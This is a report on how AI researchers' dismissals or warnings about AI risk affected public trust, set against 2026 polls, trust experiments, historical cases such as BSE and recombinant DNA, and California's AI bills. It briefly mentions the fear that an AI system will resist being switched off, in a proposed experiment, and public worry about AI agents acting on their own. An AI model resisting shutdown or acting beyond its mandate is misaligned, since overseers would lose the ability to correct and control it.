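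Insularity is also a poor explanation of the earliest dismissals, because Krueger's labmates in 2013 seemed to know nothing about the community whose habits they would have been reacting to. Later, rejection and insularity probably reinforced each other. Students whose professors called alignment a waste of time had reason to look for colleagues elsewhere, and academics then became suspicious of the separate community those students joined. Readers may fairly give less weight to an unreviewed experiment, but appearing on an odd website doesn't weaken an argument about badly specified goals.

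### What brought researchers round

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* annoyed almost every AI researcher Krueger knew. Krueger thinks they engaged with the subject only because press coverage made them feel they had to defend themselves. Bengio, one of Krueger's supervisors, blamed the worries on people reading "too much science fiction" and emailed their research group an article criticising the 2015 open letter. Krueger replied at length, and the exchange ran to 66 replies, 21 from Krueger and 11 from Bengio.

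Krueger found the arguments he heard weak. He remembers Bengio pointing out that whales have bigger brains than people and are not superintelligent. But Bengio answered Krueger, then a master's student, eleven times, so he was not simply dismissing him, even if he disagreed. Krueger recalls that Bengio soon moved from calling the concern nonsense to calling it valid but not urgent. Bengio's later account broadly supports Krueger's.

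The technology changed the wider field more than arguments did. According to Krueger, most researchers started working on alignment around 2020 because large language models did not reliably do what users wanted, and fixing that was worth money. Many of them still did not fear extinction. From 2021 onwards, though, professors who had been in the field as long as he had began coming to him, worried, and asking what they should do.

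The incentives had also changed. Transformer reports that applications to MATS, a programme that trains people for AI safety research, rose about twentyfold in three years, and Saphra calls safety a "super, super hot topic" in universities. Ahmed told Hendrix that some computer science professors accepted money from a fund set up by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried so they could spend a semester on research instead of teaching. They treated it as an ordinary grant and did not look into the beliefs behind it.

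## Polls and experiments on trust in the people who build AI

People who want researchers to take public fears seriously often warn that a dismissive reply reduces trust in the field. They assume that someone who fears AI learns how researchers have answered that fear and gets the impression that researchers don't care or are protecting their own interests. They also assume that the person then trusts researchers less and, as a result, supports different policies, such as stricter regulation or a halt to development.

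A researcher's dismissive remark may not lead to public distrust or support for regulation. A person may never hear the remark, or may find a brusque answer reassuring because it sounds confident. Someone who thinks a scientist is rude may still believe what the scientist says. People who distrust AI companies may want regulation for another reason, such as fear of losing their job. Polls from 2026 show widespread distrust and strong support for regulation, but Americans might hold both opinions even if no researcher had ever dismissed their fears. Experiments can show more about causes, although most of the relevant ones concern scientists in other fields.

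### American opinion in 2026

In June 2026 the Pew Research Center asked 3,488 American adults how they felt about the growing use of AI in daily life. McClain and Park (2026) report in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* that 52% were more concerned than excited, up from 37% in 2021, and only 9% were more excited than concerned. They also found that 71% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024.

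In *The AI Industry Has Fumbled Its Public Image*, Tangermann (2026) cited these figures while arguing that the industry had alienated people through "fearmongering and out-of-touch outbursts". That may be true, but the figures do not show why people became concerned. Almost all of the increase came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when concern rose from 38% to 52%. Millions of people first tried ChatGPT then, and researchers began to warn publicly about extinction, so the increase has several possible explanations.

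The overall share of adults who are more concerned than excited about AI has barely changed since 2023, but it rose from 42% to 55% among those under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64. Researchers' public remarks are unlikely to be the main cause of both changes, unless the two age groups heard different remarks or had very different reasons to care about them.

Fear of catastrophe is also common. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll from late September, 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on a poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago. In that poll, 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. According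 to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, Americans wanted to slow AI development but not to stop it.

Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, compared these three polls with two others. The share who thought AI was moving too fast, or wanted companies to slow down, ranged from 55% to 77%:

| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Opinion | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University | 24–27 September | AI companies should stop or slow down until their systems' safety can be evaluated | 77% |
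| The Economist/YouGov | 2–5 October | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | AI technology in the US is developing too fast | 64% |
| Fox News | 23–26 January | The use of AI in the US is moving too quickly | 59% |
| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September | AI companies should stop or slow down | 55% |

The polls with the highest and lowest figures, from Quinnipiac and CBS, asked very similar questions about a week apart. Both asked what AI companies should do and offered four options, from stopping to speeding up. But Quinnipiac's cautious options included the words "until their safety can be evaluated", while the CBS options gave no reason or end point. With those words, the question is about whether to check a product before selling it rather than about speed, and few people would object to such a check. The difference in wording probably accounts for much of the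 22-point gap, though differences between the samples may have contributed.

People can also think AI is moving too fast without wanting American companies to slow down. In the AP-NORC poll, 54% of Republicans thought development was too fast, but in the CBS poll only 41% of Republicans wanted companies to slow down or stop. Some may oppose a slowdown because they fear it would let China take the lead, as President Trump argues.

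Two comparisons over time suggest that general opinions about AI changed little. Quinnipiac found that 53% of adults expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March, although OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face and Coxon's resignation both happened in between. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey that questioned most of the same people in late winter and again in early summer. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose from 65% to 68%, which could be due to chance. Over the same four months, however, opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61%.

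### Whom people distrust

Most polls about trust cover companies or the people who run them. In February 2026, Pew surveyed 5,119 adults about trust. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that 59% were not confident that companies would develop and use AI responsibly.

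In a Quinnipiac poll, 45% of respondents had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, another 29% answered "not so much", and only 3% trusted them a lot. Johnson (2026), in *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms*, likewise wrote that most voters did not trust these leaders to act in society's interest. A third poll, by Bentley University and Gallup, found that only 27% of adults trusted businesses in general to use AI responsibly, as Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports, but a "business" here could be a bank or a supermarket that has never trained a model. Gallup (2026) notes that attitudes toward AI in its series had improved for two years before they worsened in 2026.

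None of those three polls had a separate question about university scientists. A person who distrusts Sam Altman may have no opinion about a professor of computer science, or may not know that the two work in the same field. Other polls did not measure trust in the people who build AI. McClain and Park give no figures for it, nor does Labow's summary of the AP-NORC poll, and the Annenberg survey had no question about it.

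*Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) came closer to measuring trust in researchers. It used a national panel of American adults from 2023 to 2025 to compare opinions of AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general. The questions covered whether scientists were credible, prudent, unbiased, willing to correct their mistakes and beneficial to society. AI scientists rated worst overall. The difference came from one part of the prudence score, the belief that AI science causes unintended consequences.

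People seem to have rated AI scientists lower because of what their technology does. If they mainly distrusted the scientists for brushing off criticism, the gap should have appeared in the questions about bias or correcting mistakes. Responding to critics more politely would therefore not be enough to restore trust. However, some respondents may have blamed the technology's consequences on scientists who ignored warnings, in which case dismissing criticism would still have contributed to the low ratings. The study also treats "AI scientists" as one group, although some work for companies and others for universities. On the website of the Annenberg Public Policy Center, Walter made a recommendation more about oversight than tone, saying that the public's unease "invites transparent, well-communicated ongoing assessment" of how well regulation works.

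A poll by the Future of Life Institute (2025) suggests that the public distinguishes scientists from companies. Americans' top three choices for who should determine the development of very advanced AI were international scientific organisations, government regulators and independent scientific organisations. The companies developing AI came fourth. However, the institute campaigns on AI risk, and the word "independent" makes an option sound attractive. People can also want a scientific body to decide without believing what an individual scientist says. Even so, university researchers should not assume that the distrust of executives found in other polls extends to them.

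### What people hear and how they interpret it

Gottfried and colleagues found that about half of Americans had heard a lot about AI, up from 26% in 2022. But people can hear a lot about chatbots and data centres without learning what any researcher thinks. *Scientific risk communication about controversial issues influences public perceptions* cites earlier research in which the American public could not name a living scientist, and notes that people encounter scientists mainly through the news, films and television. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, leading sources of information about AI included social media, traditional news and science communicators. Most people therefore get researchers' words second-hand and shortened, as happened to Ng's remark about Mars.

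It is easier to show that people heard the warnings than that they heard the jokes and reassurances of 2014 to 2016. Coxon's posts drew more than 100 million views, though one person can account for many views. Nobody has comparable figures for the jokes and reassurances, and few people who heard them would remember them now.

Walter and colleagues found that people's media use and politics predicted their opinions of climate scientists and scientists in general much better than their opinions of AI scientists. This is a little indirect evidence that people did not learn to distrust AI scientists from news about how those scientists behaved, because if they had, their choice of media might matter more. But that choice would also matter little if every outlet covered AI in much the same way.

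The evidence that people suspect self-interest is better. In May 2026, CBS News (2026) asked 2,064 adults what AI companies and developers were trying to do by encouraging the use of AI. Some 78% thought they wanted to give themselves more power, and the same share thought they wanted to replace human workers. But 71% thought they wanted to make scientific and medical advances, and 68% to make tasks easier. At least 49% must have chosen both power and scientific advances. Many people evidently think AI's makers have both good and selfish aims.

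The pollsters did not ask what had given people this impression. They could have formed it by watching how companies treat their staff, without hearing a researcher dismiss anyone's fears. The phrase "companies and developers" also combines executives with engineers.

Someone can believe that researchers are honest and unselfish but still think they find the public's worries silly. Existing questionnaires could measure this impression. *Perceptions of science, science communication, and climate change attitudes in 68 countries* describes a scale for trust in scientists that covers competence, integrity, benevolence and openness. For example, people rate scientists from "not open to feedback" to "very open to feedback", and rate how much scientists care about people's well-being. The survey asked about scientists in general, but pollsters could ask the same questions about AI researchers at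 universities and at companies. Unlike a single question about trust, the answers would show whether people think these researchers are incompetent, dishonest, uncaring or merely unwilling to listen.

### Experiments on humility, uncertainty and advocacy

Koetke, Schumann and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of seeing scientists as intellectually humble on trust in scientists*, tested whether people trust scientists more when they see them as intellectually humble, meaning aware that their knowledge is limited and that they might be wrong. This is close to the question of how researchers come across when they dismiss a worry. The team ran five studies with 2,034 participants in total and registered its plans beforehand so that it could not choose its hypotheses after seeing the results.

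The first study measured existing opinions, and people who saw scientists as humble also trusted them more. In the next three, the team described a scientist to some participants as high in intellectual humility and to others as low. Participants who read about the humble scientist found the scientist more trustworthy and were more inclined to believe the research. The effect did not depend on the scientist's gender or race in the studies that varied them. The topics came from medicine, psychology and climate science.

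These studies compared high humility with low, so they are as much evidence that arrogance reduces trust as that humility increases it. The effect of arrogance is more relevant to AI researchers. Koetke and colleagues warned scientists in particular against "expressing overconfidence, being unwilling to course correct or disrespecting others' views", and a researcher who calls a worried person's fear "science fiction" risks giving all three impressions. But the participants read a description of a scientist's character. In real life, people have to infer character from what a scientist says, and they may disagree about whether a blunt answer is arrogant or just clear.

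The fifth study tested ways for scientists to show humility, and the results were less encouraging. *Trust in scientists hasn't recovered from COVID. Some humility could help (2024)* reports that when scientists stressed the limits of their methods or results, people thought them humbler but trusted the research less. Only a more personal expression of humility made scientists seem humble without reducing trust in the research. A loss of trust is not always bad, though, because readers who learn that a study has serious limits ought to rely on it less.

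In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) tested whether people trust a number less when told how uncertain it is. Across five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, 5,780 participants saw figures on subjects such as immigration and global warming. Some saw only the figure, while others also saw its uncertainty, either as a numerical range or in words. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was in words.

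The two sets of results are compatible. People can see from a range how far a number might be off, but a general remark about a study's limits leaves them guessing how bad the problem is. Researchers who discuss AI risk might therefore lose less trust by giving a range than by saying "nobody really knows". But van der Bles and colleagues used figures that statisticians and scientists had estimated from data. Hinton's range of 10% to 20% for the chance of an AI catastrophe looks similar but rests on personal judgement, and people who understand the difference may react differently.

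Researchers also worry that campaigning will make them look biased. *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* (John Kotcher and colleagues, 2017) showed each of 1,235 Americans one of six statements by a fictional climate scientist, ranging from a report of a finding to a call for a specific policy. Participants rated the scientist's credibility about equally high for five of the statements, including one that called for limits on carbon dioxide from power stations. The rating fell only when the scientist recommended building more nuclear power stations. None of the six statements affected trust in climate scientists as a whole.

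The result suggests that people object to some policies more than to advocacy itself. A researcher who signs a call for independent safety tests, which 86% of Americans support in Quinnipiac's poll, probably risks less credibility than one who demands a permanent ban. But *Scientific risk communication about controversial issues influences public perceptions* found that warning about a disputed risk can also change how people perceive a scientist's politics. That danger may be growing for AI researchers as Democrats and Republicans increasingly disagree about AI.

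Later experimenters have distinguished between the kinds of trust that advocacy might affect. In *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism*, participants separately rated a scientist's expertise, integrity and benevolence, as well as how hypocritical the scientist seemed. The hypocrisy rating would be useful in studies of AI, because a lab employee who warns of extinction while helping to train the next model may seem expert and caring but also hypocritical. An overall rating of trust could not show which impression mattered most.

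### Whether fear of extinction displaces other fears

Richards and colleagues, and later Albergotti, argued that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), which reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants, again with plans registered in advance. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits.

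Headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms, which worried them much more. Quinnipiac's poll found a similar pattern after the 2023 letters and three more years of warnings. Although 73% of Americans had some concern about human survival, 52% were more worried about people using AI to do harm, and 33% were more worried about AI agents acting on their own.

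The experiments are strong evidence against the idea that fearing one thing makes readers worry less about another. They are weaker evidence against the argument Richards and colleagues made, which was mainly about legislators' limited time. Testing that argument would require records of bills from before and after the warnings of 2023.

Headline experiments can also miss an effect that builds up slowly. Most participants had probably read about AI's harms many times before, so a few more headlines might have had little effect even if years of coverage would have a larger one.

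### One text compared with years of headlines

None of these experiments showed people an AI researcher answering a worried member of the public. Koetke and colleagues came closest, but their participants had no earlier opinion of the scientists they read about, whereas three-quarters of Americans already distrust the leaders of AI companies. Someone who thinks the people who build AI want power may see a humble answer from one of them as public relations, so humility might help a university researcher but not an executive.

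The experiments also differ from real life because participants read one text, usually with some care, and gave their opinion soon afterwards. Outside the laboratory, people half-read conflicting headlines for years. In the spring of 2023, a newspaper reader could learn within about a week that leading researchers considered reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority and that Ng could not see how AI would cause it. An experiment with one speaker cannot show how such disagreement affects trust.

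These differences can distort the results in either direction. The experiments may exaggerate an effect by measuring it within minutes, since it could fade by the following week. They may also understate an effect, since repetition could strengthen an impression that a single text barely creates. Kotcher and colleagues found that one scientist's statement did not affect trust in the whole field, but many dismissive remarks by a field's most famous members might.

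A better test would start with a common fear, such as that an AI system will resist being switched off. Experimenters could randomly assign participants to read one of three replies, from a researcher who calls this science fiction, one who gives reasons for thinking it unlikely, or one who gives reasons and also names evidence that would change their mind. They could tell half of each group that the researcher is a professor and the other half that the researcher works for an AI company. Participants would rate how much the researcher cared about people's worries before rating their trust in the researcher, so that experimenters could separate reactions to the researcher's apparent incredulity from a general dislike of the answer. Participants would also say which policies they supported, and answer the same questions again some months later. A fourth group that read no reply would show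 whether saying nothing is better or worse than calling the fear science fiction.

### From distrust to support for policy

If people come to trust researchers less, it is unclear whether they will want different policies. Polls cannot settle what officials would then do. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds (2025)* notes that researchers had neglected how the public's sense of AI's risks relates to its trust in the industry and in those who govern it.

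In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 86% wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Distrust can't explain all of the support for standards. Even if everyone who distrusted the leaders supported the standards, about 10% of all respondents, or around two-fifths of those who trusted the leaders, must have supported the standards too. People can want safety standards for companies they trust, as they do for airlines.

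Changes in party opinion give another reason to doubt a simple connection between confidence in AI and support for regulation. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident in late 2024 that AI would act in the public interest. By August 2026, 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans were. Yet 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation, a much smaller difference than one would expect if confidence determined views on regulation. The Annenberg survey found a wider gap on a related question, with 80% of Democrats but only 58% of Republicans saying the government had done too little to regulate AI. The Rutgers figures also measure confidence in AI, which is not the same as trust in the people who make it.

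Party politics also affects trust in institutions. Gottfried and colleagues found that between 2024 and 2026, as the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, the share of Democrats without confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI rose 20 points to 74%, while the share of Republicans fell from 70% to 61%. The parties hardly differed in their confidence in companies in 2024, but by 2026, 65% of Democrats lacked confidence in them, compared with 53% of Republicans. Supporters of both parties had heard from the same researchers, so the researchers' manner is a poor explanation for why Democrats' and Republicans' views changed differently.

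General trust in science may matter too. In a large American survey, Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, found that people's trust in science and their attitude to precaution were both associated with how concerned they were about AI. The link with trust is a correlation, so distrust of scientists might make people worry about AI, worry about AI might make them distrust scientists, or a cautious outlook might cause both.

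A survey by Just Capital, which studies how companies treat the public, found in 2026 that 78% of Americans who use AI every day supported pausing or slowing development so that each new model could be evaluated more carefully. A large majority of AI users thought a slowdown would help build trust in the models. This is weak evidence that it would, because people often predict their own reactions badly. But the survey asked about what companies do, while the experiments on humility, uncertainty and advocacy mostly tested what scientists say.

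## Cases in which experts' reassurance or doubt shaped policy

Real disputes last for years and can affect people's health or income, whereas experiments on trust usually end within an hour and participants lose nothing if the scientist is wrong. Judges and scholars have studied what experts said, and what followed, in three older disputes from other sciences. The disputes over AI policy are newer, and nobody yet knows which experts were right.

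### Mad cow disease

In 1986 British vets identified a new and fatal brain disease in cattle, bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), and people feared they could catch it from beef. In February 1989 a government working party under the zoologist Richard Southwood judged this risk remote, but added that the implications would be extremely serious if it was wrong. For years afterwards, ministers and officials cited the word "remote" as though the matter were settled.

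In May 1990 researchers at Bristol University reported a disease like BSE (mad cow disease) in a cat, a sign that BSE might cross between species. The same year the agriculture minister, John Gummer, insisted that British beef was safe and fed his four-year-old daughter a beefburger to show his confidence. According to The Irish Times' *Avoiding a health scare led on to a national tragedy*, new findings guided government decisions between 1990 and 1996, but officials did not pass them on to the public. In March 1996 ministers announced that people had probably caught the disease from cattle. The human form has killed 178 people in Britain.

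Lord Phillips, a senior judge, investigated for two and a half years and concluded in his October 2000 report that the government had not deliberately lied. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Britain Minimized ‘Mad Cow’ Illness, Report Says*, ministers and civil servants had believed the risk was remote and wanted to prevent a panic and protect beef exports. Phillips called their campaign of reassurance a mistake and described its aim as "sedation". He found that the public felt betrayed in 1996 and that the disease had damaged confidence in official statements about risk.

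His finding on trust is a judge's reading of documents and testimony, not a measurement, but it is hard to dismiss because he had access to the officials' own papers. The scientists on Southwood's working party had stated their uncertainty, and other people left it out when they repeated the conclusion. A company's press office or a minister could do the same with an AI researcher's careful estimate of a danger.

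The experts' opinion was also only one cause of the government's actions. In a Commons debate recorded in Hansard (2001), an MP cited Phillips's view that a political wish for a "culture of deregulation" had worsened failures to enforce safety measures. Ministers had commercial and ideological reasons to prefer the calmer reading of the science. The government later set up the Food Standards Agency. Just Food's *UK government to respond to BSE report* credits the agency with giving the public the independent advice it had lacked.

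Unlike with AI, officials held most of the evidence on BSE. Their public statements largely agreed, so the public had little warning that the official view might change. Anyone who follows AI has heard leading researchers contradict each other for a decade.

### The sheep farmers of Cumbria

In May 1986 thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl reactor onto the hills of northern England. Scientists and politicians immediately called the effects negligible. On 20 June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in several areas, including Cumbria, and scientists assured farmers that the ban would last about three weeks. After three weeks, the government extended it indefinitely. In *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992), the sociologist Brian Wynne used long interviews with the farmers to explain how the scientists lost their trust.

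A short ban in June cost the farmers little, because few hill lambs are ready for sale before late August. An indefinite ban could have ruined them, because the valleys do not have enough grass to feed a year's lambs through the autumn. The government then let them sell contaminated sheep if they marked them, but the price of marked sheep collapsed. Lowland farmers bought the sheep cheaply, waited for the caesium to leave the animals' bodies and sold them at a profit. Scientists kept advising the hill farmers to wait, and some who waited missed the deadline for compensation.

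The scientists had based their forecast on studies of alkaline clay, which binds caesium so that plants cannot absorb it. But the Cumbrian hills are acid peat, where the caesium stayed mobile and kept passing from the soil to the grass to the sheep and back. The scientists took about two years to discover this. By then they had also ignored the farmers' knowledge of sheep. Researchers fenced sheep into small plots to test whether a mineral called bentonite would bind the caesium, despite farmers' warnings that animals used to roaming the open fells would lose condition and ruin the experiment. They later quietly abandoned the experiment for the reason the farmers had given.

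Wynne argues that people judge scientific advice partly by how the institutions behind it have treated them. The farmers lived near the Sellafield nuclear complex, where a reactor fire in 1957 had spread radioactive material over much the same area. Farmers poured away contaminated milk for weeks and did not protest openly. The extent of the cover-up became public only after 1987. When scientists said that the caesium came from Chernobyl rather than Sellafield, many farmers had reasons to doubt them, although scientists who were wrong about the soil might still have been right about the source.

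The scientists' overconfidence caused much of the damage in this case, and Wynne observes that they did not even admit a serious mistake. But he studied one unusually close-knit community that already felt neglected by the government. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans later re-examined the case and warned against completely erasing the boundary between experts and the public. They wanted to separate expertise from the political right to take part in a decision. The farmers' expertise on sheep and fells gave them knowledge the scientists needed, but it did not make them experts on the chemistry of caesium.

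Inspectors in Cumbria could measure the caesium in sheep, which showed within weeks that the reassurance was false. Nobody can similarly measure the chance of losing control of AI, so a mistaken researcher could go on reassuring or alarming people for much longer.

### Recombinant DNA

Biologists learned in the early 1970s to splice genes from one organism into another, and some feared they would create a dangerous new germ. In July 1974 a committee under the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to pause certain experiments. Researchers met at Asilomar in February 1975 to decide whether to end the pause. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) admitted in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* that the hazards were extremely difficult to evaluate, and wrote that "this ignorance" had compelled them to advise considerable caution.

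The scientists recommended that most of the work resume, behind barriers that matched the estimated risk. The safest experiments required only laboratory coats and a ban on eating, while the riskiest required air locks, filtered exhaust and a shower on the way out. The scientists relied above all on bacteria weakened so that they could not survive outside the laboratory, and told researchers to test this rigorously before using them as a safeguard. They postponed some experiments entirely, such as copying the genes for toxins, and expected to loosen or tighten the rules as they learned more.

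The scientists at Asilomar had made these choices largely among themselves. The public became involved the following year, when Harvard planned a laboratory for such work in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and a local newspaper ran the cover line "BIOHAZARDS AT HARVARD". The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, called a public hearing. *Hypothetical Risk* (1976), a film in MIT's archive, shows him asking the scientists to "refrain from using the alphabet", meaning abbreviations that lay people could not follow.

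The researchers' caution made some residents more afraid. Bob Neer, who later helped write the city's rules for private laboratories, told Cambridge Day (2026) that people took the voluntary pause as an admission of guilt. Councillors asked whether the risk was zero and reacted badly to answers about probability. Engagement at first increased fear here, although its supporters tend to assume that it calms people.

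Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported that the Cambridge city council voted 5–4 in July 1976 for a three-month moratorium on the riskier experiments. The council later extended it by three months. James Sullivan, the city manager, then had to choose who would review the research. In a letter for the City of Cambridge (1976), he explained why he had rejected a panel of scientists. He wrote that scientists were in dispute, so it would be hard to find any without preconceived views, and that some had an interest in the research they would be controlling. He also rejected a panel of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, because the two sides would compete to win over the neutral members.

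Sullivan appointed local residents instead, including a nun, a structural engineer, a nurse and a former mayor. He let them hire scientific consultants and obtain the laboratory's plans. They heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. They agreed unanimously that the research could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than the federal ones. In February 1977 the council voted down Vellucci's proposal for a complete ban, as Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research* reported at the time. The council adopted nearly everything the residents had recommended, with Vellucci voting in favor.

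The new rules required each institution to write a manual of its procedures (City of Cambridge, 1977). According to the National Library of Medicine, universities also had to give their workers specific safety training and include laboratory technicians on the committees that oversaw the research. The committee seats gave a say to technicians, who would be among the first people harmed by an accident.

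Gizmodo reports that Tom Maniatis, then a young Harvard biologist, moved his laboratory to Cold Spring Harbor because of the controversy. But about 130 biotechnology companies now hold permits in Cambridge, and Sam Lipson, the city's director of environmental health, told Cambridge Day that clear rules helped attract them. That is plausible, though Harvard and MIT would probably have drawn such companies anyway.

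No known public health crisis has come from the research. This could mean that the precautions worked or that they were unnecessary. The Harvard geneticist George Church told The Harvard Crimson that almost all of the debate concerned accidental release, and that people ignored the possibility of someone using the technique as a weapon.

Scientists greatly influenced this outcome by openly discussing the danger: they raised the question, disagreed in public and then testified for months. Local politics also mattered, since Vellucci enjoyed fighting with Harvard. Berg's openness had limits. According to the National Library of Medicine, he and others protested when the US health secretary, Joseph Califano, later added non-scientists to the federal advisory committee on recombinant DNA. They argued that lay members would not understand the issues, although the residents of Cambridge had already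 given some evidence that lay people could.

Commercial pressure on recombinant DNA research in 1975 was much weaker than it is on AI research today. The technique had no practical application yet, and most of the researchers worked in universities that depended on government grants, so they could stop for a few months without losing customers or alarming investors.

### Doubt as a political tool

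The officials who vouched for British beef believed what they said, but people sometimes express doubt for less innocent reasons. In *October Newsletter* (2018), Seth Baum, director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, introduced two papers on doubts about superintelligence. He was concerned that people might use such doubts for political ends. He distinguished intellectual scepticism, which aims to understand a subject better, from politicised scepticism, which people voice in public to achieve something else.

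From the 1950s, cigarette companies promoted the idea that scientists had not settled whether smoking caused cancer, and argued that governments should therefore not regulate smoking. Other industries did the same over acid rain and global warming. These industries only had to make the science seem unsettled, not prove that their products were safe, because officials are reluctant to impose costs on a business while experts appear to disagree.

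Baum thought this strategy of spreading doubt could work even better for AI. Scientists outside the tobacco industry studied the effects of smoking, but many of the people best able to judge AI are building it, which he compared to leaving lung cancer research to the agronomists who grow tobacco. Many academics also doubted superintelligence without industry paying them to, because they remembered the AI winters, and the public would find their independence persuasive. The doubt could also last indefinitely, because no simple laboratory experiment shows what a machine much cleverer than people would do, as one can show that carbon dioxide traps heat.

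In 2018 he found only hints of such a campaign, regarded most of the debate as honest, and did not say that the sceptics were wrong. He cited Etzioni's apology to Bostrom as a sign of good faith, since people who run smear campaigns rarely apologise.

Critics can object that Baum's approach treats sincere doubt as strategy. His definition depends on motive, which outsiders can rarely see. He suggested that the psychologist Steven Pinker's doubts might serve a larger story about human progress, but conceded that nobody had documented Pinker's motives. His companion paper concerned superintelligence "misinformation", a word that fits the claim that cigarettes are harmless better than a forecast nobody can yet check. Even a proven motive would not show that a sceptic's argument is wrong.

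Baum's partial answer is that other people can exploit an honest doubt. If a professor says superintelligence is centuries away, a lobbyist may quote the remark to defeat a rule about something else. This gives the professor a reason to say exactly what the doubt covers, but no obligation to keep quiet. Politicians and companies can make use of warnings too. Baum noted that companies, for example, might express concern about superintelligence to look responsible and so avoid regulation, much as polluters advertise their concern for nature.

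The comparison with tobacco fits organisations best, because their conduct can be checked against what their own scientists know. ExxonMobil's scientists confirmed that the climate was warming while the company's publicity cast doubt on it. No similar evidence has emerged about academics who doubt that AI will cause extinction.

### California's SB 1047

In 2024 California's legislators voted on SB 1047, a bill about AI dangers that famous researchers openly disagreed over. State senator Scott Wiener's bill would have covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Their developers would have had to follow a written safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down and pay for outside audits. The state's attorney general could have sued a developer that failed to take reasonable care if its model then contributed to a catastrophe,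 such as mass deaths or a cyberattack that did $500 million of damage.

Hinton, Bengio and Russell supported the bill in a joint letter with the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, and called it a bare minimum. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whose collection of labelled images helped start the boom in neural networks, opposed it in Fortune. She argued that developers who feared being sued would stop releasing their models openly, and that universities and small companies would suffer most. Ng also opposed it, because he thought legislators should regulate harmful uses of AI and not the technology itself. LeCun, by then chief AI scientist at Meta, agreed with Li and Ng.

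Experts on both sides had interests that their opponents could point to. Meta releases models openly and would have faced new liabilities. Li had founded a start-up with money from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that campaigned against the bill. Supporters had less equity at stake, though some had built a public role on warning of catastrophe. The companies were divided too. More than a hundred current and former employees of frontier labs asked the governor to sign the bill, while OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic, after winning amendments, said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

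Politicians chose experts who supported their positions. Wiener cited Hinton and Bengio, while Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, cited Li when she came out against the bill. Zoe Lofgren, another California Democrat in Congress, complained that the bill focused on hypothetical existential risks and neglected harms such as discrimination and misinformation. Richards and colleagues had made the same argument about distraction in 2023, but the bill would not have prevented separate laws on discrimination.

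The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He wrote that the state could not afford to wait for a catastrophe, but that a law aimed only at the largest models could give people a false sense of security, since smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He then asked Li and two other academics to help develop better rules.

The disagreement among researchers probably made the veto easier to defend, because Newsom could reject the advice of two pioneers of neural networks without appearing to reject science. Legislators heard the same disagreement and voted for the bill, so it cannot have been decisive for them. Industry opposition mattered at least as much to Newsom, whose state depends heavily on technology companies for jobs and taxes.

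Later events give some support to this view. In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, another bill by Wiener, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Researchers still disagreed about extinction, but the new bill had no comparable liability for catastrophes and would cost companies much less. It also drew on the report by Li and her colleagues, so the experts had an influence too, mainly on what kind of rule was acceptable.

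### Washington in 2026

The lab employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 wanted Washington to help build tools to slow AI development, not an immediate slowdown. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of them and said "they don't want a pause". They wanted the option to pause, with a neutral third party to verify that every company was complying.

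On 8 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause "because the Chinese won't pause", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. He added that if China pulled ahead on AI, "nothing else matters". Two days earlier Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had written that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at maximum speed for much longer.

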